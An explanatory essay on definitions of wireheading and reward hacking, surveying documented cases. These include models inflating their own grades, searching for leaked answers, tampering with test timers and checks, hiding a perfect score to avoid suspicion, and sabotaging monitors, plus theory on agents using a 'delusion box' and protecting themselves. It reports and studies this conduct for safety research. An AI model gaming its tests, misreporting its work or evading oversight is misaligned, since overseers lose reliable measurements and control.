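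This reply is about which domes an agent would build, whereas Armstrong's argument is about which domes the word describes. Even if no AI ever built a medium-sized dome, someone who imagined one would not know what to call it. The reply is also too strong as a prediction. If ten barometers stand on neighbouring roofs, one dome over the district may be easier to build than ten separate ones, and an AI that aims only for high readings would then build it. A learning system that has not found the best policy might build domes of any size. Still, the commenter has a point about practice, because an agent rewarded for readings has no reason to go on enlarging its domes once the readings are high. Most of the domes it builds will therefore probably be small and easy to classify.

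Another commenter suggested that the AI could more easily destroy every barometer but one and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. If it survived the trip, that barometer would correctly measure an enormous pressure, but its reading would be worthless as evidence about the Earth's air. This example shows why Armstrong's definition depends on what a channel is intended to measure.

### Sorting by what the agent tampers with

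Size is only one way to divide the cases. One can also follow the reward along its route from the world to the agent and ask at which point the agent interferes. The machine learning researcher Leo Gao did this in *Clarifying wireheading terminology* (2022), a short guide to four things that people call wireheading:

- **Gaming the specification.** The agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not mean to encourage. Gao also calls this reward hacking.
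- **Tampering with the reward function's inputs.** The agent makes the reward function receive what it would receive if all were well. Gao's examples are tampering with a sensor and virtual reality.
- **Changing the reward function.** The agent alters the rule that turns inputs into reward. Gao's examples include meditation.
- **Tampering with the reward signal.** The agent interferes with the reward on its way to the learning algorithm, for example by setting the register that holds it. Drugs that act on dopamine receptors are the human example. Gao reserves the word "wireheading" for this kind.

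The weather AI could release carbon dioxide, fake the barometer readings, rewrite the formula so that low pressure counts as high, or set the register to its maximum.

Gao describes an agent that games the specification as "caring about the real world in the wrong way", and says the other kinds involve not caring about the real world at all. Any agent can game a specification, even without access to the machinery behind its reward. An agent can tamper with its inputs only if its reward function cannot observe the true state of the world. It can change the function or the signal only if it is embedded, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on and can reach its own workings. A robot that could open its own casing is embedded in this sense, but a chess program that can only name moves is not.

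Tom Everitt went further and stopped using the word "wireheading". In a comment on Armstrong's post, he wrote that he now put everything under reward hacking or reward corruption. He divided this into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. Tampering can affect the reward function, the observations or the preferences of a person who gives feedback. He suggested that Armstrong's definition amounts to "tampering with goal measurement" in these terms. He thought a phrase such as "reward function tampering" was clear even to someone who had not read its full definition.

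Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed tampering in detail in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They count interference with a reward function's output as tampering with the function, whereas Gao separates changing the function from changing the signal. The rats with electrodes are an example of tampering. Another would be a capable agent that exploited a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, where a particular sequence of moves lets a player run arbitrary code. The agent could use the bug to set its score directly. Like the boat, it would only be playing the game, but its moves would change the program that keeps the score.

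Tampering with inputs is harder to define, because every agent affects what it observes. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that an agent tampers when it changes the relationship between the world and the reward function's input beyond the range its designers intended. The definition also has to specify which features of the world matter. If the robot holds a picture in front of its lens, the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it, but the image no longer has the intended relationship to the floor, which the camera was there to observe. Likewise, the barometers under the domes still measure the air that touches them but no longer indicate the pressure outside. Using carbon dioxide leaves the relationship intact, so it is gaming rather than tampering.

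The paper is less clear about where gaming ends. Its introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, but a later passage describes tampering with inputs as "a specific variety of gaming", in which false inputs make the reward function give the wrong reward. Both descriptions make sense, because an AI that builds domes has interfered with its information and has also exploited a reward function that relied too heavily on barometers. A better reward function might detect that the barometer readings conflict with every other sign of the weather. Everitt's two categories therefore clearly separate the boat from the rat, but both include cases like the domes.

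### Agents that can reach their own parts

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, follow the same route in smaller steps. An ordinary theoretical agent is "dualistic", meaning that its actions affect the state of the world and nothing else. A partially embedded agent can also act on some of the parts through which it observes and evaluates the world. Majha and colleagues identify six targets:

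1. the reward signal
2. the reward function
3. the current observation
4. the process that turns the state of the world into observations
5. the agent's current belief about the world
6. the process by which the agent updates its beliefs

What an agent has reason to attack depends on how its reward is computed. Faking observations gains it nothing if reward depends directly on the state of the world, but if reward depends on observations, a cleaning robot has reason to close its eyes so that it sees no dirt. One proposed fix is to base reward on what the robot believes, because closing its eyes would not convince it that the dirt had gone. Majha and colleagues point out that this also gives the robot a reason to tamper with its beliefs. If it can find where its memory stores its belief about the floor, it can write "clean" there.

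They illustrated the signal, function and observation strategies with a simulated agent that moves around a grid collecting reward from dispensers. Stepping on a blue tile replaced one of the agent's parts. In the version that replaced the reward signal, the agent then received about 10 quadrillion points at a time. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took it. Since the researchers put the tile there, the simulation shows that such agents will use an available shortcut, but not how often real agents would have one.

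Majha and colleagues treat any action on these internal parts as wireheading, and call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if access to those parts makes it behave differently from a dualistic agent. They acknowledge that this includes too much, since an agent might act on these parts to improve the way it collects observations. The robot with a stained lens, for example, would be wireheading if it wiped the lens, even though its owner would welcome that. Armstrong's definition excludes this case because it requires that the channel stop measuring the goal. Majha and colleagues also conjecture that every misalignment between an agent's goals and its designers' is either wireheading in their sense or specification gaming, and give the boat as the classic example of specification gaming.

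More recent work on language models draws a similar boundary. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, whose models graded their own work, call wireheading a subset of reward hacking. In the ordinary reward hacking they describe, the reward function measures what it was designed to measure, but this captures the objective poorly. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement. Their formal test uses the probability O(o | s′, a) of making an observation o after an action a has led to a state s′. An action is "task-focused" if

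O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′),

so that the action affects what is observed only by changing the state.

This works well for a model that awards itself a grade, because the model chooses the grade regardless of how good its answer is. It works less well for the weather AI. If a full description of the world includes the domes, or the settings on the seized barometers, then the AI has changed its observations only by changing the state, so its actions count as task-focused. Excluding those actions requires leaving the domes out of the state or, as Everitt and colleagues did, deciding which features matter for the task.

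Tim Tyler had proposed different terms in 2011. He called the whole family "utility counterfeiting" and kept "the wirehead problem" for agents that obtain utility directly. He used "the pornography problem" for agents that obtain it by manipulating their senses, as in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfectly pleasant virtual life. Heinisch liked "utility counterfeiting" but preferred "self-delusion" to "the pornography problem". Tyler objected that a delusion is a belief held despite the evidence, and people who look at pornography do not usually believe that they have found a mate. "Utility counterfeiting" is also a difficult term, because "counterfeit" suggests a convincing fake, and the carbon dioxide produces genuine pressure.

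### The same cases in each scheme

Only Armstrong discussed all eight cases below. The entries in the other columns come from applying each scheme's wording to his examples, except for the boat, which Majha and colleagues classified themselves.

| What the agent does | Armstrong | Gao | Everitt and colleagues | Tyler | Majha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Wireheading | Signal tampering ("wireheading") | Function tampering | Wirehead problem | Wireheading: reward signal |
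| Alters the wire to the counter | Wireheading | Signal tampering ("wireheading") | Function tampering | Wirehead problem | Wireheading: reward signal |
| Threatens the judges | Wireheading | Function or input tampering | Function or input tampering | Unclear | Outside the model |
| Seizes the barometers | Wireheading | Input tampering | Input tampering | Pornography problem | Wireheading: observation process |
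| Builds small domes | Wireheading | Input tampering | Input tampering | Pornography problem | Unclear |
| Releases carbon dioxide | Not wireheading | Gaming | Gaming | Neither problem | Specification gaming |
| Teaches to the test | Usually not | Gaming | Gaming | Neither problem | Specification gaming |
| Circles for points (the boat) | Probably not | Gaming | Gaming | Neither problem | Specification gaming |

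Everyone who uses the word would apply it to an agent that rewrites its counter or alters the wire. The cases of carbon dioxide, teaching to the test and the boat are wireheading only in the broad sense, though teaching to the test might be an exception if the school were unusually ruthless. People who prefer a narrower definition disagree about the judges, the barometers and the domes. Armstrong counts all three as wireheading, while Gao and Tyler keep the word for agents that go straight to the reward.

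The judges are the hardest case to classify because their role can vary. Threatening them changes the reward function if their opinion is that function, but corrupts its inputs if the function is a program that reads what they type. Majha and colleagues assume a reward function that someone programs beforehand, with no person in the loop, so their model doesn't cover judges. The domes are unclear in this scheme because Majha and colleagues loosely describe observations as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors, and they admit that the boundary between this part and the rest of the world is hard to draw.

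### The case for each word

People who favour the broad word care most about what the cases have in common. In a comment on a second post by Armstrong, a reader called Dagon described "wirehead" as shorthand for the divergence between a measurement and what it stands for, or for doing something for a reward "rather than to achieve a real goal". On this view, it hardly matters whether a criminal prints banknotes or breaks into the bank's computer to raise his balance, because either way he has money he did nothing useful to earn. People who use the broad word also don't have to decide how narrow a measurement channel must be.

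A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* doubted that distinguishing wireheading from other reward hacking would be useful, even to people who could do it. The commenter used "wireheading" for changing a reward value directly, but thought the mitigations were the same for both. Their suggestions were a reward that matches the real goal, or several rewards that each count for less as they grow, so that abusing any one of them soon stops being worthwhile. Another commenter answered that different failures might need different mitigations. Africa and Ting take the second view and say that ordinary reward hacking calls for better specifications, whereas wireheading in their sense calls for systems that cannot control their own reward signals.

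The argument for a narrow definition also rests on what happens to the agent afterwards. A reader called avturchin suggested keeping "wireheading" for an agent that modifies itself to set its reward function to the maximum, after which nothing in the outside world can change its reward. The boat, by contrast, has to keep hitting targets and would lose points if someone removed them. Majha and colleagues make the related point that even a perfectly specified reward function is no protection if the agent can rewrite it.

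The original meaning of the word does not favour either side. Dagon accepted avturchin's case as a good example of wireheading but not as a definition, and pointed out that Niven's wireheads did not modify themselves or change any reward function. A definition that requires self-modification is narrow in a different way from the original meaning, and might exclude the people the word was invented for. *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (Armstrong, 2019), the post they were commenting on, argues that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to what someone wanted. This applies to Armstrong's own narrow definition as much as to the broad one, because nobody can identify a measurement channel without knowing what it is supposed to measure.

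Replacing "wireheading" with "reward hacking" has not ended the argument, because people now use that term more broadly too. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a strict usage in which a model hacks its reward only if its undesired behaviour scores highly on the reward function that trained it. On this usage, nobody can identify reward hacking from the behaviour alone. Many people now apply the term to any model that cheats on a task, which some readers of the post preferred to call "task gaming" or "cheating". One of them quoted a footnote in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the looser sense and explains that the term fits poorly because models receive no reward for their scores in its tests. If a model cheats there, METR takes this as evidence that cheating brought it more reward during training and that the habit has carried over. Read strictly,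 the broad definition of wireheading would also exclude cheating in these tests, and would cover only the earlier cheating that increased the model's reward during training.

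## What have learning systems done to gain reward in unintended ways?

Most recorded cases are gaming, which leaves the scoring unchanged. Tampering with the scoring, or with the information it depends on, was rare for a long time. In a 2014 survey of the subject, Yampolskiy gave two historical examples of wireheading by machines, both from Lenat's program Eurisko. By 2026, researchers were finding gaming and tampering in routine tests of commercial language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

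### From Eurisko to language models

One of the two examples is the rule that took credit for other rules' successes. In the other, Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often return in the morning to find it, in his word, "dead". The program could change the rules by which it judged its own results, and it had come to rate "making no errors at all" as highly as making productive discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko did nothing for the rest of the night. Both examples are tampering, because the parasite rule put a false entry into the record that determined the ratings and the overnight change altered the standard for judging results.

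The best-known case of gaming a reward is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program still scored 20% more than human players on average.

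In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that had learned to game their tasks would go on to tamper with their own reward. They trained models on a series of easily gamed tasks and then gave them an opportunity to edit their reward, which the models occasionally did. Because the researchers had supplied both the training in gaming and the access to the reward, the experiment showed that models can progress from gaming to tampering but did not show that this is common.

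### Models that grade their own work

Developers increasingly use language models to judge text, including text the same model has written. Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. An external measure scored every answer. For summaries, this was ROUGE, which compares the wording with that of a reference summary.

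They trained the models under three conditions:

- **Control.** The model answered, and the external score was its reward.
- **Honest.** The model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the external score was still its reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model gave itself a grade in the same way, and the grade was its reward.

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Honest and Selfgrade used identical prompts, so any difference between them had to come from what the grade controlled.

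A short proof predicted the result. Suppose that the maximum reward per round is 1, that honest work earns at most r, where r is less than 1, and that the model can always give itself a grade of 1. A model that does so in every round always earns the maximum. If it grades itself honestly in one round, it loses at least 1 − r and cannot make up the loss later, because no later reward can exceed 1. If honest work earns at most 0.8, for example, the model loses at least 0.2 points in every honest round.

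The models behaved roughly as predicted. On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, inflation reached about 0.92 in Selfgrade, but it was already about 0.55 in Honest, where a high grade earned no reward. The link between grade and reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92. Inflation in Selfgrade was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart. Mistral also inflated its grades in Selfgrade but still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

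Overconfidence may not explain all of the inflation in Honest. ROUGE measures wording shared with a reference summary, so a sound summary in different words can get a low score, and a high grade from the model may be fair. This does not affect the comparison between Honest and Selfgrade, which used the same measure.

A false grade is tampering because it corrupts the information that determines the reward. But the models did not have to break into anything, since the researchers asked them for a grade and used it. In Selfgrade, a summary's quality could affect the reward only through the grade, so training did little to encourage good summaries. The experiment shows that small models readily learn to exploit a reward they control. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not exploit it, or might do so more subtly.

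### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns programming, which is easy to score automatically. In a typical task, a model receives a copy of a software project with a known fault and earns its reward if the repaired code passes hidden tests. The faults usually come from the project's real history, so someone has already written the correct repair, and a model that finds it can pass without working out its own.

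Using the official solution is gaming, because the tests run as intended on code that works. But passing them this way is not evidence that the model could have written the code. An engineer at a company that only wanted the fault repaired would be right to use the official solution if they found it.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists several cases of this kind. In one, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the SWE-bench Pro programming tasks. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts. If the auditor was right, those successes are poor evidence of the ability the test was supposed to measure.

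On BrowseComp, a test of how well models can find information online, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then searched the internet for the answers and tried to decode them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, documented 2 attempts that succeeded and 16 that failed. METR found that the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, another set of tasks, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.

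Such cases might only reflect carelessly built tests, so *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what models do when there is no answer to find. While building training tasks, Gui had noticed models searching a project's records for the future change that contained the solution. For the experiment, he chose 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. He removed all later versions of the code from the models' copies and blocked their internet access. The models could read files and propose a repair, but could not change anything.

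Gui ran Claude Opus 4.8 and eight models from Chinese developers three times on each task. Nearly every model looked for an existing answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They looked first in the project's history for later changes, then in the storage underneath it, and finally elsewhere on the machine. They searched mostly on the hardest problems, and the models differed in how often they searched and how far they went.

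Some of Gui's choices about what counts as cheating are debatable. He treated a model as honest if it remembered the repair from its training data, although remembering an answer is no better evidence of problem-solving than finding one. On the other hand, his most serious category includes inspecting the machine's installed software. One task was to make a software package satisfy a dependency on another package, and another was to fix how a program linked to a library. An honest engineer might well inspect the installed software for either task, so some of the behaviour in that category may be ordinary diagnosis.

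None of the searches could have earned any reward, so on a strict reading of the broad definition they were only attempts at wireheading. Gui believes that models learned the habit in earlier training environments that leaked their answers. He could not examine those environments, but his explanation fits other evidence. According to Rogero, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models found some evidence that successful cheating in training strengthened the tendency to cheat. When they blocked one route to the answers, their models tried to get around the block with other commands.

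Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Checking only for implausibly high scores would have missed this.

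### Interfering with the test

Other models have interfered with the test itself. In June 2025, METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a report on some of the most capable models of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in testing language models, lists three kinds of exploit among METR's cases: exploiting visible tests, using stored answers, and manipulating the performance timer. Using a stored answer is gaming, while manipulating the timer is tampering because it makes a slow program appear fast.

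METR also varied the instructions for a programming task to see whether a plain request would stop the cheating. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

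None of the additions came close to stopping it. The differences between them may mean little. Every figure is a multiple of 5%, so METR may have made only 20 attempts with each version. If so, the apparent harm from asking for intended methods is a difference of three attempts.

Models sometimes state the plan explicitly in their chain of thought, the intermediate notes that many recent models write before they act. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues published notes that OpenAI models had produced during training. One model wrote a plan to make a checking function always return true, which is tampering because every answer would then pass. Another wrote that the tests called only one part of the program, and planned to return a success message from that part without running the rest. This is closer to gaming because it left the tests unchanged.

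The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how they were scored. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they aimed to trick the scorer or tamper with it.

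### When cheating spoils the measurement

Cheating can make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon". A model with a horizon of 10 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both count as gaming under the definitions used here, because the model obtained information it should not have had but did not alter the scoring.

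The estimate then depended on what METR did with the attempts in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense as a penalty but may underestimate what a model can do, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes may overestimate what it can do. Leaving them out left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, though it seems like a fair compromise. The upper end of that interval corresponds to more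 than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research, based on long-term trends and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also warned that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may partly reflect how the test was designed.

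### What models learn when cheating pays

A flawed reward during training sometimes produces behaviour that spreads well beyond the tasks where it first appeared. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins remarkably often. OpenAI traced this to a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. It was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI strengthened the habit by training further models on some of their answers. Rogero includes the case in his survey of reward hacking. It is unusually harmless, and the models need not have known that they were exploiting anything.

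A comparison of two related models suggests that reinforcement learning can make models cheat more in general. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by giving its DeepSeek-V3 model additional reinforcement learning. On Kunvar Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, which gives models tools and opportunities to cheat, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this difference as suggestive evidence about one family of models and advises against combining these rates with those from other tests.

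*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that "character training", which is meant to instil certain rules or values in a model, did not prevent reward hacking on new tasks. The researchers gave this training to some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that they could cheat on. They compared these copies with a model that had no character training.

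In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined whether cheating in training leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. They told models about ways to cheat, either in their instructions or through additional training documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning in settings where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat and also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems that monitored them and sabotage AI safety research. Rogero recounts that when Anthropic tried to correct this with training based on human feedback, the misbehaviour disappeared from casual conversations but persisted in more complex tasks.

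The cheating in this study was wireheading, but the later sabotage mostly was not, because it did not have to gain the models any reward. The result suggests that a flaw in a programming test can affect behaviour that has nothing to do with programming. It does not show how often models would discover the same tricks by themselves, since the researchers described the tricks to them beforehand. The wider misbehaviour decreased when the researchers told models during training that the cheating was acceptable.

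*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adapted both of Anthropic's set-ups for four smaller public models. It used 1,461 programming contest problems for training and another 163 for testing. A lenient grader that the models could fool determined most of the reward, while a strict grader checked the same programs without affecting the reward. Comparing the two graders' results makes the gap between observed and true reward easy to measure. For example, if 70% of programs passed the lenient grader and only 50% passed the strict one, 20% of programs would have passed undeservedly. This works only if the strict grader has no loopholes of its own.

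### Do more capable models cheat more?

Results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's comparison found that they generally did, with GPT models as an exception. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with faulty tests, showed the same overall pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. On SpecBench, which uses long programming projects, more capable models cheated less. Rogero concludes that the evidence is mixed on how often capable models cheat, but that their methods have become more sophisticated.

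More capable models may cheat more because they can find tricks that weaker ones would miss, or less because they can solve more problems honestly. Thaman found that some models that behaved well on standard tasks began to cheat on harder versions, and Gui saw the most searches for answers on his hardest tasks. If difficulty triggers cheating, newer models may cheat less on a fixed set of tasks only because they find those tasks easy.

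Rates from different tests are hard to compare for more basic reasons. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a report on reward hacking should state:

- what it counts as one case
- whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code
- how many independent runs the researchers made
- how they decided that something was an exploit
- whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole

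Of Cursor's successful attempts, 63% involved a known solution, while METR's 80% figure for MirrorCode covers all attempts, including failures. Because the denominators differ, the two figures cannot show which test produced more cheating.

### Tests that invite cheating

Many experiments make cheating unusually attractive. In ImpossibleBench, researchers take ordinary programming tasks and change the tests to contradict the instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails, so cheating is easy to count because every pass is a case of it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used these tasks for its measurements.

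The drawback is that an honest model can only fail or report the contradiction. A high rate therefore shows how a model behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may be rare in ordinary work. What the user wants may also be unclear. If the instructions call for sorting names from A to Z but the test passes only if they are sorted from Z to A, a model might reasonably assume that the test is right and the instructions contain a mistake. Gui's tasks had real solutions, but he selected them because they were hard enough to provoke cheating, so his results do not show how models behave in ordinary work.

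Records of actual use avoid this problem. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, searched transcripts of people working with programming agents for cases where the agents exaggerated their success or weakened the processes for monitoring or reviewing their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

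An agent that exaggerates its success tampers with the information a human judge receives. But a deployed agent may not be rewarded for a user's approval. As with METR's tests, the behaviour may be a habit that earned reward in training, or it may have another cause. An agent that claims success after a failed repair might also believe the repair worked.

### What gets reported

Much of the evidence about commercial models comes from their developers or from outsiders who depend on those developers for access. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that the review concerned confidential information and said that none of its conclusions had changed. It also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not regard the arrangement as formal oversight.

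Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto the final report, but each could withdraw without public notice until it approved any of its private information for publication. They could also remove private details, which METR mentioned only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

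These arrangements probably hide some misconduct, but other kinds of selection make cheating look more common. Researchers tend to publish striking examples, and a test that finds no cheating is less likely to attract attention. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, say they deliberately picked their most vivid transcripts. Companies that monitor their models closely may also report more incidents than companies that do little monitoring. A list of known cases is therefore a poor guide to which company's models cheat most.

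Fewer reports in future might not be good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

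Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's output stated that it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5's did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting these statements cannot show whether the newer model recognised fewer tests or recognised them without writing this down.

### What the models understood

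A model's written reasoning is the most obvious place to look for evidence that it knew it was cheating. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the reward hacking episodes in his benchmark, but the models often presented their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Such a model may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have produced a convenient justification.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its work. Their test did not rely on written reasoning. When a model does something that the user wants and the grader rewards, an observer cannot tell which of them it is following, so the researchers created cases where the two conflict.

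Researchers further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then tested both copies in a situation where they had promised a supervisor something and could finish their task only by breaking the promise. If a model's beliefs about the grader had no effect, both copies should have broken the promise about equally often.

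They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on its abilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as reinforcement learning continued. In 14 programming tests of coding style, the late version was also more likely than the earlier one to follow the grader's supposed preferences, although the strength of this trend varied between tests.

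Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its original level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The comparison between the two copies controls for any such effect, because both sets discussed honesty, but the individual percentages do not. The results also come from unfinished versions of o3, not the version OpenAI released.

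A second experiment linked this tendency to reward hacking. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model in the character training study, and a version of it that others had trained to reward hack. Their documents shifted behaviour towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to reward hack. Learning to exploit particular tests seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

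In tests designed to detect such behaviour, the two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted in its favour in 39–42%, so checking only their written reasoning would have missed some cases. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but hidden information indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model openly chose to satisfy the grader. When a model wrote nothing about the grader, its action alone does not show whether it had thought about it.

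The experiment shows that the models' beliefs about the grader affected their behaviour. It does not show whether the models pursued reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, and Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both. The researchers planted the beliefs through training because models can recognise a direct question as a test. When the researchers stated the conflict openly, one model explained that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

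## Which agents would seek reward this way, and must they want it?

An agent can wirehead without aiming at reward. Suppose two cleaning robots spend their days with their cameras covered. The first worked out where its points came from, predicted that covering its camera would bring more, and went to find a cloth. The second backed into a curtain by accident, received 9 points and became more likely to do it again. Both wirehead in the broad sense, because both gain reward while the floor stays dirty. But they would react differently if someone took the curtain down. Theorists who predict what wireheading agents will do have mostly considered agents that plan, like the first robot.

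### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what a perfect planner would do if it could control its own senses. They based their agents on AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by Marcus Hutter. Such an agent considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives each a probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could carry out this calculation, but the ideal is useful for working out what an agent would have reason to do if it weren't limited by its intelligence.

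A delusion box sits between the agent and the world and can rewrite everything the agent observes. At each step, the agent gives the box a small program, and the box runs it on the incoming observation before passing on the result. The program initially changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with any other.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can tell the box to replace that number with 1. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Ignoring it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), since Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

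p > 1 / (2 − r).

A robot that earns 6 points in 10 steps by cleaning averages 0.6 points per step, so it would turn to the box once it was about 71% sure the box existed.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It therefore uses the box to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If the goal is really 20 steps away and the box can fake it in 5, a chance of about 1 in 33,000 that the box exists is enough to make the box worth trying. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to produce monotonous observations.

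Only the knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to use the box. It gains utility by ruling out possible worlds, and observations it wrote itself cannot give it new information about the world outside.

Ring and Orseau describe these as arguments rather than full proofs. They also assume that the agents have already explored enough to be as certain about the box as the arguments require, and a cautious agent might never explore that much.

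An agent that has given itself the maximum reward may still act to protect itself. In a second version of the set-up, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that receives no reward. There, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its own program intact, because it already has the maximum reward and can only make sure that this continues. It can still watch for danger, because it only has to fake the reward and can leave the rest of its observations alone.

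The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see when they use the delusion box, and Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to the effect of drugs on people. A goal-seeking agent might therefore try to make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

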